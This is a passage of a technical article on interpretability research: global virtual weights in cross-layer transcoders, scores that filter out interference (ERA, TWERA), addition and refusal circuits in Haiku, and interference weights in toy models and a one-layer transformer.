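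The global weights include only the direct path, because the other two paths depend on the prompt's attention patterns or on which intermediate features are active. A table of global weights therefore omits any effect that one word has on how the model processes another.

### "Say a game name"

Even for direct paths, the weights were hard to interpret. One feature in 18L, which the researchers labelled "Say a game name", promotes the names of games as the next token. When they ranked its connections by size, a few made sense, such as those with another "Say a game name" feature and with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many of the largest had no clear relation to games.

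The researchers attribute this to interference between the millions of features that share the residual stream. To see how common interference was, they sampled 1,000 features that were active on arithmetic prompts and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample may have missed rare tokens on which both features fire. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later studied the problem in a network small enough to check more closely.

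### Weighting by activity

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by activity statistics from real text. They call one version the expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}.$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct contribution of the source to the target, counting only tokens where the target is active.

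ERA treats all tokens on which the target is active alike, although weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning. The researchers therefore preferred a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V_{st}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The fraction is an average of the source's activation, weighted by the target's activation. A token where the target has activation 9 counts nine times as much as a token where it has activation 1. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ also keeps the score from being low merely because the target is rarely active.

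Three invented pairs of features show what the score does.

| Virtual weight | Behaviour in the data | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two features are never active together | 0 |
| 0.1 | The source has activation 5 whenever the target is active | 0.5 |
| −3 | The source silences the target every time | 0 |

The first pair has a large weight that never affects the model on this data, and TWERA correctly removes it. The second has a small weight, but the source is strongly active whenever the target fires, so its TWERA is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the target is active on 1% of tokens, the ERA is only 0.005. TWERA wrongly gives the third pair a score of zero. The source keeps the target off, so the two are never active together and the product $a_t a_s$ is always zero.

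The error gets worse as the inhibition gets stronger. Suppose the target would have activation 10 without the source, and the source has activation 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. A weight of −4 reduces the target to 6 on the tokens where the source is active and gives a score of −1.5. A weight of −8 reduces it to 2 and gives a score of −1.33. At −10, the target's activation on those tokens and the score are both zero.

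In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and topics inhibit "can't answer" features that are active by default. A connection that switches the "can't answer" features off completely would score zero, even though it is part of the reason the model answers a question at all.

TWERA improved the list for "Say a game name". The other game feature and ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, most of the unrelated features disappeared, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. But some high-scoring connections had extremely small virtual weights. For example, a weight of 0.01 gets a score of 0.5 if the source has activation 50 whenever the target fires. Two features that both respond to chess will often be active together even if neither has much effect on the other, so a sensible-looking list may partly reflect which topics occur together in text. The researchers acknowledge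 that TWERA relies heavily on these statistics and does more to the ranking than remove large interference weights.

### One sum, then ten thousand

Another way to avoid interference is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition of numbers below 100, which also let them compare an attribution graph with the global weights behind it.

The researchers began with the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. To see what each feature responds to, they recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. Each plot completely describes how a feature responds to these sums. Such a complete description is impossible for features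 that respond to general text.

The attribution graph splits the calculation into parallel paths. On one, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the two numbers, and one of these paths produces a sum of roughly 92. Together, the last-digit and size features promote 95. This differs considerably from the method taught in school, since nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a one.

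The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. This answer has the same last digit as 9 + 9, as if the 6 had been replaced by the other 9. The match may be a coincidence, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. There is better evidence that the two paths are separate, because suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the size estimate but left the last-digit path alone.

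### Why a lookup table is needed

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of single-digit sums, and the researchers call it a lookup-table feature. A single layer of features can't include one that detects every pair of digits whose sum ends in 5, although such a feature might seem more efficient.

Attention brings information about both numbers to the equals sign, and a feature adds up what it reads. Before the nonlinear step, its input has the form $f(a) + g(b)$, where $f$ depends only on the first number and $g$ only on the second (any constant can go into $f$). Suppose a feature should fire whenever the sum is 5, and therefore for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives

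$$\big[f(1) + g(4)\big] + \big[f(2) + g(3)\big] = \big[f(1) + g(3)\big] + \big[f(2) + g(4)\big].$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive. The feature would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

Detecting each pair of digits in an earlier layer solves the problem. One feature can detect a final 6 together with a final 9, for example by adding 1 for each and subtracting 1.5, so that its input is positive only if both are present. Another can detect a final 7 and a final 8 in the same way. A feature in a later layer can then add up the outputs of these detectors and fire if any of them is active.

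### From a single graph to the weights behind it

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains only the detectors that fire on that prompt. To find the rest, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between all features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They used data to choose the features but didn't multiply the weights by any measure of activity. For 18L, they published a map of 2,931 features.

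Most of the connections within this group make sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to lookup-table features, which connect to features for the sum. The features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the 6 + 9 feature, as in the attribution graph, and also from the 7 + 8 feature and others that were inactive on the original prompt. Many features also push the output directly towards numbers consistent with what they detect. Almost none of them represents the complete answer before the very last layers.

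The global weights therefore showed a more general version of the circuit, but they cover only the steps after attention has moved information about the two numbers to the equals sign. The attribution graph also includes the attention paths that move this information.

In a companion study of Haiku, the same group found that the 6 + 9 feature also fires outside arithmetic prompts, in lists of academic references. One of these lists ends with volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with 9 + 9 features, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that at least part of the circuit is general, since the text doesn't present the year as an addition problem.

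Addition is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers could check every feature on every possible input. This check corrected numerous mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a 6 + 9 feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the examples. Someone reading global weights for ordinary language would have no such check, and a connection between two mislabelled features would be misleading even if its weight were accurate.

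### Harmful requests

The other successful example is closer to what people would want to check with such a method. Haiku has features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests. The companion study traced the global weights backwards from one such feature and found features for specific categories of harm, many of which also fire on ordinary documents. Tracing the weights forwards led to features involved in refusing.

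The researchers compared these connections with attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these had strong global connections to one another. CLTs trained on general text, without the conversations used to fine-tune the model, contained very few refusal features. This fits the idea that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during its initial training and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

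The evidence from the weights is weaker here than for addition, because the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA. A feature for hacking and a feature for harmful requests will both be active when a user asks for help with hacking, and this alone raises the score of any positive weight between them. The agreement with the attribution graphs is some reassurance, but the graphs are also biased towards features that are active together on such prompts.

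### Why most connections stayed unreadable

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these successes are limited and that they mostly found the global connections between features difficult to understand. Interference is one likely cause, and Olah and colleagues later considered it a central issue in moving from explanations of single prompts to an account of the whole model.

Attention is the other likely cause. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, the important step is which position a head attends to, and direct weights don't capture this. One could calculate a separate table of weights for the path through each head, but the tables would be useful only if one already knew when the head attends from one position to another. They would also miss paths that go through several heads in a row. The researchers think a solution probably requires learned features for attention, or replacement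 heads that are easier to interpret.

The features may also be too specific for a readable map. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" fired on only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs tended to have more specialised features. A researcher can group by hand the few features that are active in an attribution graph, but in a global map a single idea such as "predict the word 'during'" is spread over many features, each with its own list of connections.

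### Do the weights describe Haiku?

Even a perfectly readable table would describe the CLT, and might not describe the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could match the original layers exactly on its training data and still compute a different function, in which case the two would disagree on unfamiliar inputs. This problem is especially serious for a global reading, because its main advantage is supposed to be covering inputs nobody has tried.

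A simple test is to run the model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers. This is demanding because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. On text where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the version with the largest CLT agreed with 18L on only half of the tokens.

To compare the internal steps, the researchers made the same small change in 18L and in its replacement and measured the effects in later layers. They used a version of the replacement corrected to match the model on one prompt, and froze attention in both. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The similarity declined gradually over later layers, while the errors in the size of the effect grew much faster. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation divisors partly causes the size errors. Larger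 CLTs were slightly less faithful on this test, although they reconstructed the layers' outputs better.

Interventions on individual features reveal less about global weights than they appear to. Adding a source feature's decoder vectors to the original model's residual stream increases the input to any target whose encoder vector has a large inner product with them. The same multiplication defines the virtual weight, so Ameisen and colleagues say that such experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm the direct links. The experiments really test whether the change in the target leads to the predicted changes later in the model. They don't show that the original MLP layers produce the source's output for the reason suggested by the source's encoder.

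### Skipped steps

Training can favor a CLT that gets the model's steps wrong. A CLT feature can write to many layers, which is useful when the model repeats the same information, but this also lets an early feature directly produce a result that the model computes later in several steps.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven features for Copenhagen, which the CLT replaced with features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read. But in the separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other. The CLT's graph doesn't include this interaction, so it leaves out a real part of the process if the original model works this way.

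The penalty in training makes such shortcuts cheap. For each active feature it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec} \rVert\, a\big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, $a$ is the feature's activation and $\lVert W_{dec} \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Suppose the CLT needs to write a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Four separate features have a total decoder length of 4. A single feature that writes to all four layers has a length of only $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 1 + 1} = 2$. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, writing to further layers costs almost nothing.

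In a later experiment, researchers built a network by hand to see whether this happens in practice. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a neuron in the second layer fires only if both are positive. The CLT reproduced the outputs perfectly for all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. Separate transcoders trained on the same network represented the two steps separately. Someone reading the CLT's virtual weights would therefore miss the connection between the comparisons and the answer, even though the real network's calculation fails without it.

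A table is an easy solution when there are only 16 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many inputs to list. The evidence from real models is more indirect. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers throughout. We would expect this difference if the CLT moved some of the later computation into earlier layers. But nobody knows the true steps in GPT-2, so we can't tell how much the CLT has left out.

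### Features that are neurons

Another check is to compare transcoder features with the original neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for 13 published transcoders, mostly in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

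In late layers, these made up a minority of all features but around half or more of the activations. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

The neuron features also seemed to account for most of what the transcoders got right about the original layer. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while the other features alone gave about 0.05. When they retrained transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

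Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in an addition circuit. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Published transcoders for that layer contained features matching these neurons, and removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect. The addition features in Haiku may likewise be close to individual neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study Haiku.

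If a feature is nearly a copy of a neuron, its virtual weights probably reflect something real about the model, but a researcher could get nearly the same numbers without training a transcoder. The remaining features are harder to judge. Some have clear meanings that no single neuron has. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But a feature can have a clear meaning without being one of the steps the model uses.

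Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at CLTs for two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result fits the argument about skipped steps, but it could also occur if the connections are faithful, because a feature that combines the work of neurons in several layers, which is what CLTs are designed to find, would not closely match any one of them.

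### Training for fewer connections

TWERA removes connections after training. A proposed alternative is to train the CLT so that each feature has only a few connections. Each virtual weight has an on/off switch, set the same way for all inputs. Training penalises the number of switches that are on and requires the features to reconstruct the original activations using only the remaining connections. Training can switch off a weight between features that are never active together, since that weight serves no purpose. A negative weight that silences its target can remain, so the method avoids TWERA's problem with inhibition.

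A researcher tried this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and added autoencoders for the attention layers so that features could also connect through them. Reconstruction improved with more connections, and many features and connections in a small sample made sense. But in the version he examined, a typical feature still had about 100 connections, reconstruction was poor, and many features never activated. He doubted that this gave much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders.

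The method also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain which positions the heads attend to. It needs a switch for every pair of features, which makes it impractical for a CLT with millions of features unless most pairs can be ruled out in advance. It might not prevent skipped steps either, since a shortcut from an early feature to a late layer may need fewer connections than the sequence of steps it replaces.

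## Interference weights in a toy model

Many of the largest virtual weights in 18L connected features with no obvious relation to each other. Even if researchers knew exactly which features a model uses, the weights between them could still be misleading, because every connection passes through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features.

### Three features in two dimensions

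Suppose a model has features for chess, Hebrew text and plotting code, but only two dimensions to store them in. Its task is to output each feature unchanged. The intended circuit is therefore the identity matrix, with a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features.

Three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement according to *Toy Models of Superposition* is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Let these directions be the columns of $W$. If the model reads each feature along the same direction it writes it, the virtual weights are

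$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every pair of different features has a virtual weight of −1/2. A researcher who had labeled every feature correctly would conclude from these weights that the chess feature suppresses the Hebrew feature, that the Hebrew feature suppresses the plotting-code feature, and so on, although the task involves no such suppression.

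These weights cause little error because a ReLU follows them. If only chess is active, with activation 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU correctly sets the two negative ones to 0. If chess and Hebrew are both active, their outputs are 1/2 instead of 1. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 1% of the inputs where any is active.

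No other choice of directions would give the identity matrix, because a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 and the identity matrix for three features has rank 3. Olah and colleagues call this problem weight superposition. When features share dimensions, the weights between them must share dimensions too.

With five features, the model can arrange their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring features then have a virtual weight of about 0.31, and the other pairs have about −0.81. The positive weights could activate the wrong features, so the model learns a slight negative bias that reduces this interference.

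### Two definitions

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, published in July 2025, Olah and colleagues studied the same problem with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The model is

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The virtual weights $U = W^\top W$ form a table of 10,000 entries. Only the 100 on the diagonal belong to the intended circuit.

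The researchers consider two ways to define interference. The first compares the virtual weights with ideal ones, roughly the weights the model would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}.$$

The second removes one weight at a time and measures the change in the loss, the error that training minimises:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U).$$

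A weight is real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and interference if removing it makes no difference or improves the loss.

The two definitions agree in the triangle. The ideal weights are the identity matrix, so each −1/2 is interference under the first definition. Removing the weight from chess to Hebrew corrects the Hebrew output when both features are active and never makes any output worse, so that weight is also interference under the second.

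The definitions can give different results for other weights. Suppose a weight should be 1 but compression has shrunk it to 0.7. Under the first definition, interference contributes −0.3, while under the second, the whole weight is real because the model needs it. The second definition can therefore be used to classify weights but not to correct their values.

They can also disagree when features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that a model can arrange correlated features so that their interference strengthens the signal instead of adding noise. For example, if months and holidays often appear together, a positive weight between them makes each output more accurate on average. This weight is interference when measured against an identity circuit, but removing it would increase the loss. Networks with very few hidden dimensions, or with a training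 penalty on large weights, tended to learn such arrangements.

Researchers know the ideal weights in a toy model because they chose the circuit. To find them in a real model, they would have to make every virtual weight separately adjustable and train them all on a lot of data. Olah and colleagues warn that this training could also add connections the original model never had. The second definition requires measuring every weight separately. For a CLT with 30 million features, like the one for Haiku, either approach would involve hundreds of trillions of weights.

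### Comparing two training runs

If interference is a by-product of how a model happens to pack its features, another training run should produce different interference. Olah and colleagues trained a second model with different starting weights and random data, then plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

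They had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. When they trained the models fully, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two runs. The interference became more structured but still differed.

The same group had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared matching features from two one-layer language models. The toy result shows that weight superposition can produce this pattern, which supports the suspicion that the language models contained interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later measured interference directly in a trained transformer.

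However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that a weight is real. In the triangle, every successful run gives the same six weights of −1/2, because rotating or reflecting the triangle leaves the angles unchanged. A researcher who compared two runs would wrongly conclude that all six are part of the intended circuit.

The packing also depends on which features occur together. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features and never activated features from both groups on the same input. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a negative weight into an inactive feature leaves its ReLU output at zero.

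### Why a size threshold fails

In the first toy model, it would be fairly easy to remove much of the interference by ignoring small weights. But in the 2023 language model, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had real and interfering weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, which has to learn

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a fixed table of weights between 128 features, and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The features fall into eight blocks of 16, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model has to pass everything through 16 dimensions, using separate matrices for writing and reading:

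$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b), \qquad U = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}.$$

Of the 16,384 virtual weights, only about 205 should be nonzero. Some of these are small even in the ideal circuit, and compression changes them. Real and interfering weights therefore overlap in size. For example, a threshold low enough to keep a real weight of 0.2 also keeps an interfering weight of 0.3.

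The researchers had to search for a setup that produced this overlap. In some versions, both training runs ended with the same arrangement of features, so comparing them was useless. They also couldn't find a version where the desired pattern survived full training. The toy model therefore shows that weight superposition can cause this overlap, but not how common the overlap is in real models.

### Cheap substitutes for the loss test

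Measuring every weight's effect on the loss takes too much compute in a large model, so Olah and colleagues compared four scores that are easier to compute: the size of the weight, its average contribution when the target is active (ERA), the target-weighted version of ERA (TWERA), and how often the two features it connects are active together. As the ground truth, they counted a weight as real if removing it increased the loss by more than 0.0001.

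The researchers first measured precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights selected. But recall counts all real weights equally. If using a score to select weights picks out only 20 of 200 real weights, recall is 10%, even if those 20 account for most of the loss that the real weights prevent. When the researchers replaced recall with the total loss effect of the selected weights, they found the results much more promising.

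This test may be unfair to the scores that use activity. They can remove weights between features that never occur together, but the toy model has no such pairs because its inputs are independent. On the other hand, the test doesn't cover the mistake TWERA makes with strong inhibition, because all the intended connections in this model are positive.

### Learning which weights to keep

In September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues) tested a learned alternative on the harder toy model. The method gives every virtual weight an adjustable score. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ and converts the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. It multiplies each weight by its multiplier, measures the model's loss, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because $k$ keeps changing, training produces one ranking of the weights that should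 work whether a researcher keeps ten or a thousand.

Arora and colleagues also tested Expected Gradients, an older method that estimates a weight's importance from how sensitive the loss is to it at random points between zero and its full value. Both methods did far better than the four scores that take little compute. When they compared precision with the total loss effect of the selected weights, both methods came close to the best possible ranking.

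The methods differed more when the researchers kept only the highest-ranked weights and removed all the others at once. Matryoshka attribution gave the best results, and the reduced model sometimes had a lower loss than the full one. So removing interference can improve a model's predictions as well as make it easier to interpret.

Removing weights together is a better test than adding up their separate effects, because interference weights can cancel. Suppose two features are always active together and have weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to a third feature that is active for other reasons. Removing either weight alone changes the third feature's output by 0.3 and may increase the loss, but removing both changes nothing. The one-at-a-time definition would count both weights as real, even though the pair is unnecessary.

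The comparison somewhat favours Matryoshka attribution, because its training minimises the same kind of loss that the test measures. Arora and colleagues also changed the original model slightly by freezing the matrix that compresses the inputs, because this was the most reliable way to reproduce the earlier patterns. Matryoshka attribution still needs one score per virtual weight, which is easy with 16,384 weights but not with trillions.

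### Can safety research ignore interference?

Filtering out interference is useful only if the interference doesn't matter for the question at hand. Olah and colleagues think it can probably be ignored when studying whether a model is aligned, or at least that it matters much less than the real weights, because it is essentially noise that training allows but doesn't select for. They say they aren't fully convinced, and that whether interference can be ignored may determine whether the whole model can be explained.

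The main reason for doubt is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. Suppose 100 features each have an interference weight of 0.1 to a target feature. Activating one of them at 0.1 adds 0.01 to the target's input, which a negative bias can easily cancel. Activating all 100 at 0.1 adds 1, which may be enough to make the target fire wrongly. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such a combination, but an attacker can construct one.

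Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples made the models more robust and reduced superposition. In the models that Gorton and Lewis compared directly, average interference was about twice as high without this training.

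Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that such training makes toy models store fewer features, and that the features they drop tend to have the most harmful interference. In one test with 100 features, the models dropped exactly the 70 that he had designated as easy to disrupt. He had also made these features 30 times weaker than the others, so the split may not be as clean on real data.

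*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It calculates the best attack on small linear classifiers from the weights alone. This attack changes each input in proportion to how much that input interferes with the choice between two classes. Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. In this case, a prompt-independent analysis that left out interference would have missed why the attacks work.

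The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed image classifiers' activations better when the classifiers were more robust, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted patterns in larger image classifiers, mostly ones where they had added a narrow layer to force superposition. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause.

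None of this shows that interference affects a model's goals, so Olah and colleagues may still be right about alignment. But a weight counts as interference only because of its average effect on a particular set of inputs, so a description that omits interference weights could be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on unusual or adversarial inputs.

### Are compressed weights sums of simpler ones?

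Another way to remove interference would be to recover the larger circuit from the compressed weights. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies how to recover data with few nonzero entries from a smaller set of measurements. Its methods would require the compression to be linear, so the weights of a network that performs two tasks would have to be the sum of the weights for each task. Some methods that split a network's weights into learned parts make a similar assumption.

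Olah and colleagues made this assumption in earlier work but now doubt it, and they give a simple counterexample. A model has to double each of two features but has only one dimension to store them in. It represents the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If the first has activation 3, the model stores 3 and multiplies it by 2 to get 6. If the second has activation 3, the model stores −3 and multiplies by the same 2 to get −6, which represents 6 for the second feature.

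Each task on its own needs a weight of 2. If compressed weights were sums, the shared weight would be 4, and the model would quadruple both features. The actual weight of 2 can't be split into 1 + 1, because a weight of 1 doesn't double a feature. The researchers suggest that weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum, at least when their signs agree, which would give 2 here.

One could reply that the weight of 2 is already one meaningful part, because doubling is a single operation that both features use. Olah and colleagues accept that this description is tempting when the weight is perfectly shared. It seems less natural when features overlap without being exact opposites, because their circuits then share weights only partly and need different values. They give the 128-feature model as an example but don't work through how its weights combine.

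Circuits can share a weight and still add up to it. For example, a shared weight of 2 could be 0.5 from one circuit plus 1.5 from another. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that circuits in real models probably share many parameters, and tests its method on a toy network where they do. The doubling example is a stronger objection to addition because each circuit needs the entire weight. It shows that addition can fail, but not how often this happens in trained language models.

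## Interference weights in a one-layer language model

Unlike with the toy models, nobody knows in advance what circuits a language model should learn from text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore trained a transformer small enough that they could compute all its virtual weights, and measured how individual weights affect its predictions. They count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

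### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

The model has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every linear path is a product of matrices that stays the same for every prompt. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text was 3.38 nats, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3%. Guessing at random would give a loss of 8.32 nats.

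Because individual neurons often have several meanings, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer. They added the transcoder's errors back as an error term, so the expanded model produces the same outputs as the original.

Each place in a text supplies two inputs, a token and a position number. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs. "Tokens" in the table below covers both kinds. The virtual weights fall into six families.

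| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | A current token to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | A current token to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| QK | A current token to an earlier one, in one head's attention scores | 104.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An attended token to a possible next token, through one head | 83.9 million |
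| Tokens→OV→Features | An attended token to a transcoder feature, through one head | 83.9 million |

These add up to about 331 million weights, roughly a hundred times the model's 2.9 million parameters. The expansion adds no information about the model. The 256 numbers in a token's embedding help determine its weights to all 4,096 logits, so training can't adjust one of these weights without changing others. A trained model may therefore keep a harmful weight because the parameters that produce it also produce useful weights.

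### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training data includes academic paper titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. It predicts "E" after the token "IN".

The model predicts "E" by adding the scores from three paths. The direct path, from the current token and its position, scores " Mrs" highest. The attention path favours "ely", although every token of the word so far has been in capitals. The MLP path favours "ATION", which would make the nonexistent word "ACETYLCHOLINATION". None of the paths ranks "E" first, but it has the highest total because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

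The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", the end of a word such as "institutions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" anywhere in the training set. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

This is probably the most convincing example of interference in a trained language model. Both ends of the weight are tokens, so the problem can't come from a transcoder that found the wrong features. There would also be no reason for such a large weight to exist if training could set each virtual weight separately.

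### How far a weight moves the output

The weight to "utions" does little damage in practice because other paths lower that token's score so much that its probability stays tiny. To take this into account, Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

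Here $p$ lists the probability of each possible next token, $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the entries of $a$, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the logits. Multiplying out $a^\top F a$ gives $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$.

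The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A weight therefore matters only if it raises the logits of some plausible tokens relative to others. The factor of one half makes the result approximate the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The approximation is most accurate for small changes.

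For a weight into a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. If the source is a token, $s$ is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a token has a weight of 3 to a continuation with probability 0.0001 and a weight of 1 to another with probability 0.2. When the token is present, the larger weight contributes ½ × 9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00045, and the smaller one contributes ½ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The smaller weight is nearly 180 times as effective.

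The researchers computed this score for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E". The rest of the top few are also capitalised, pronounceable continuations.

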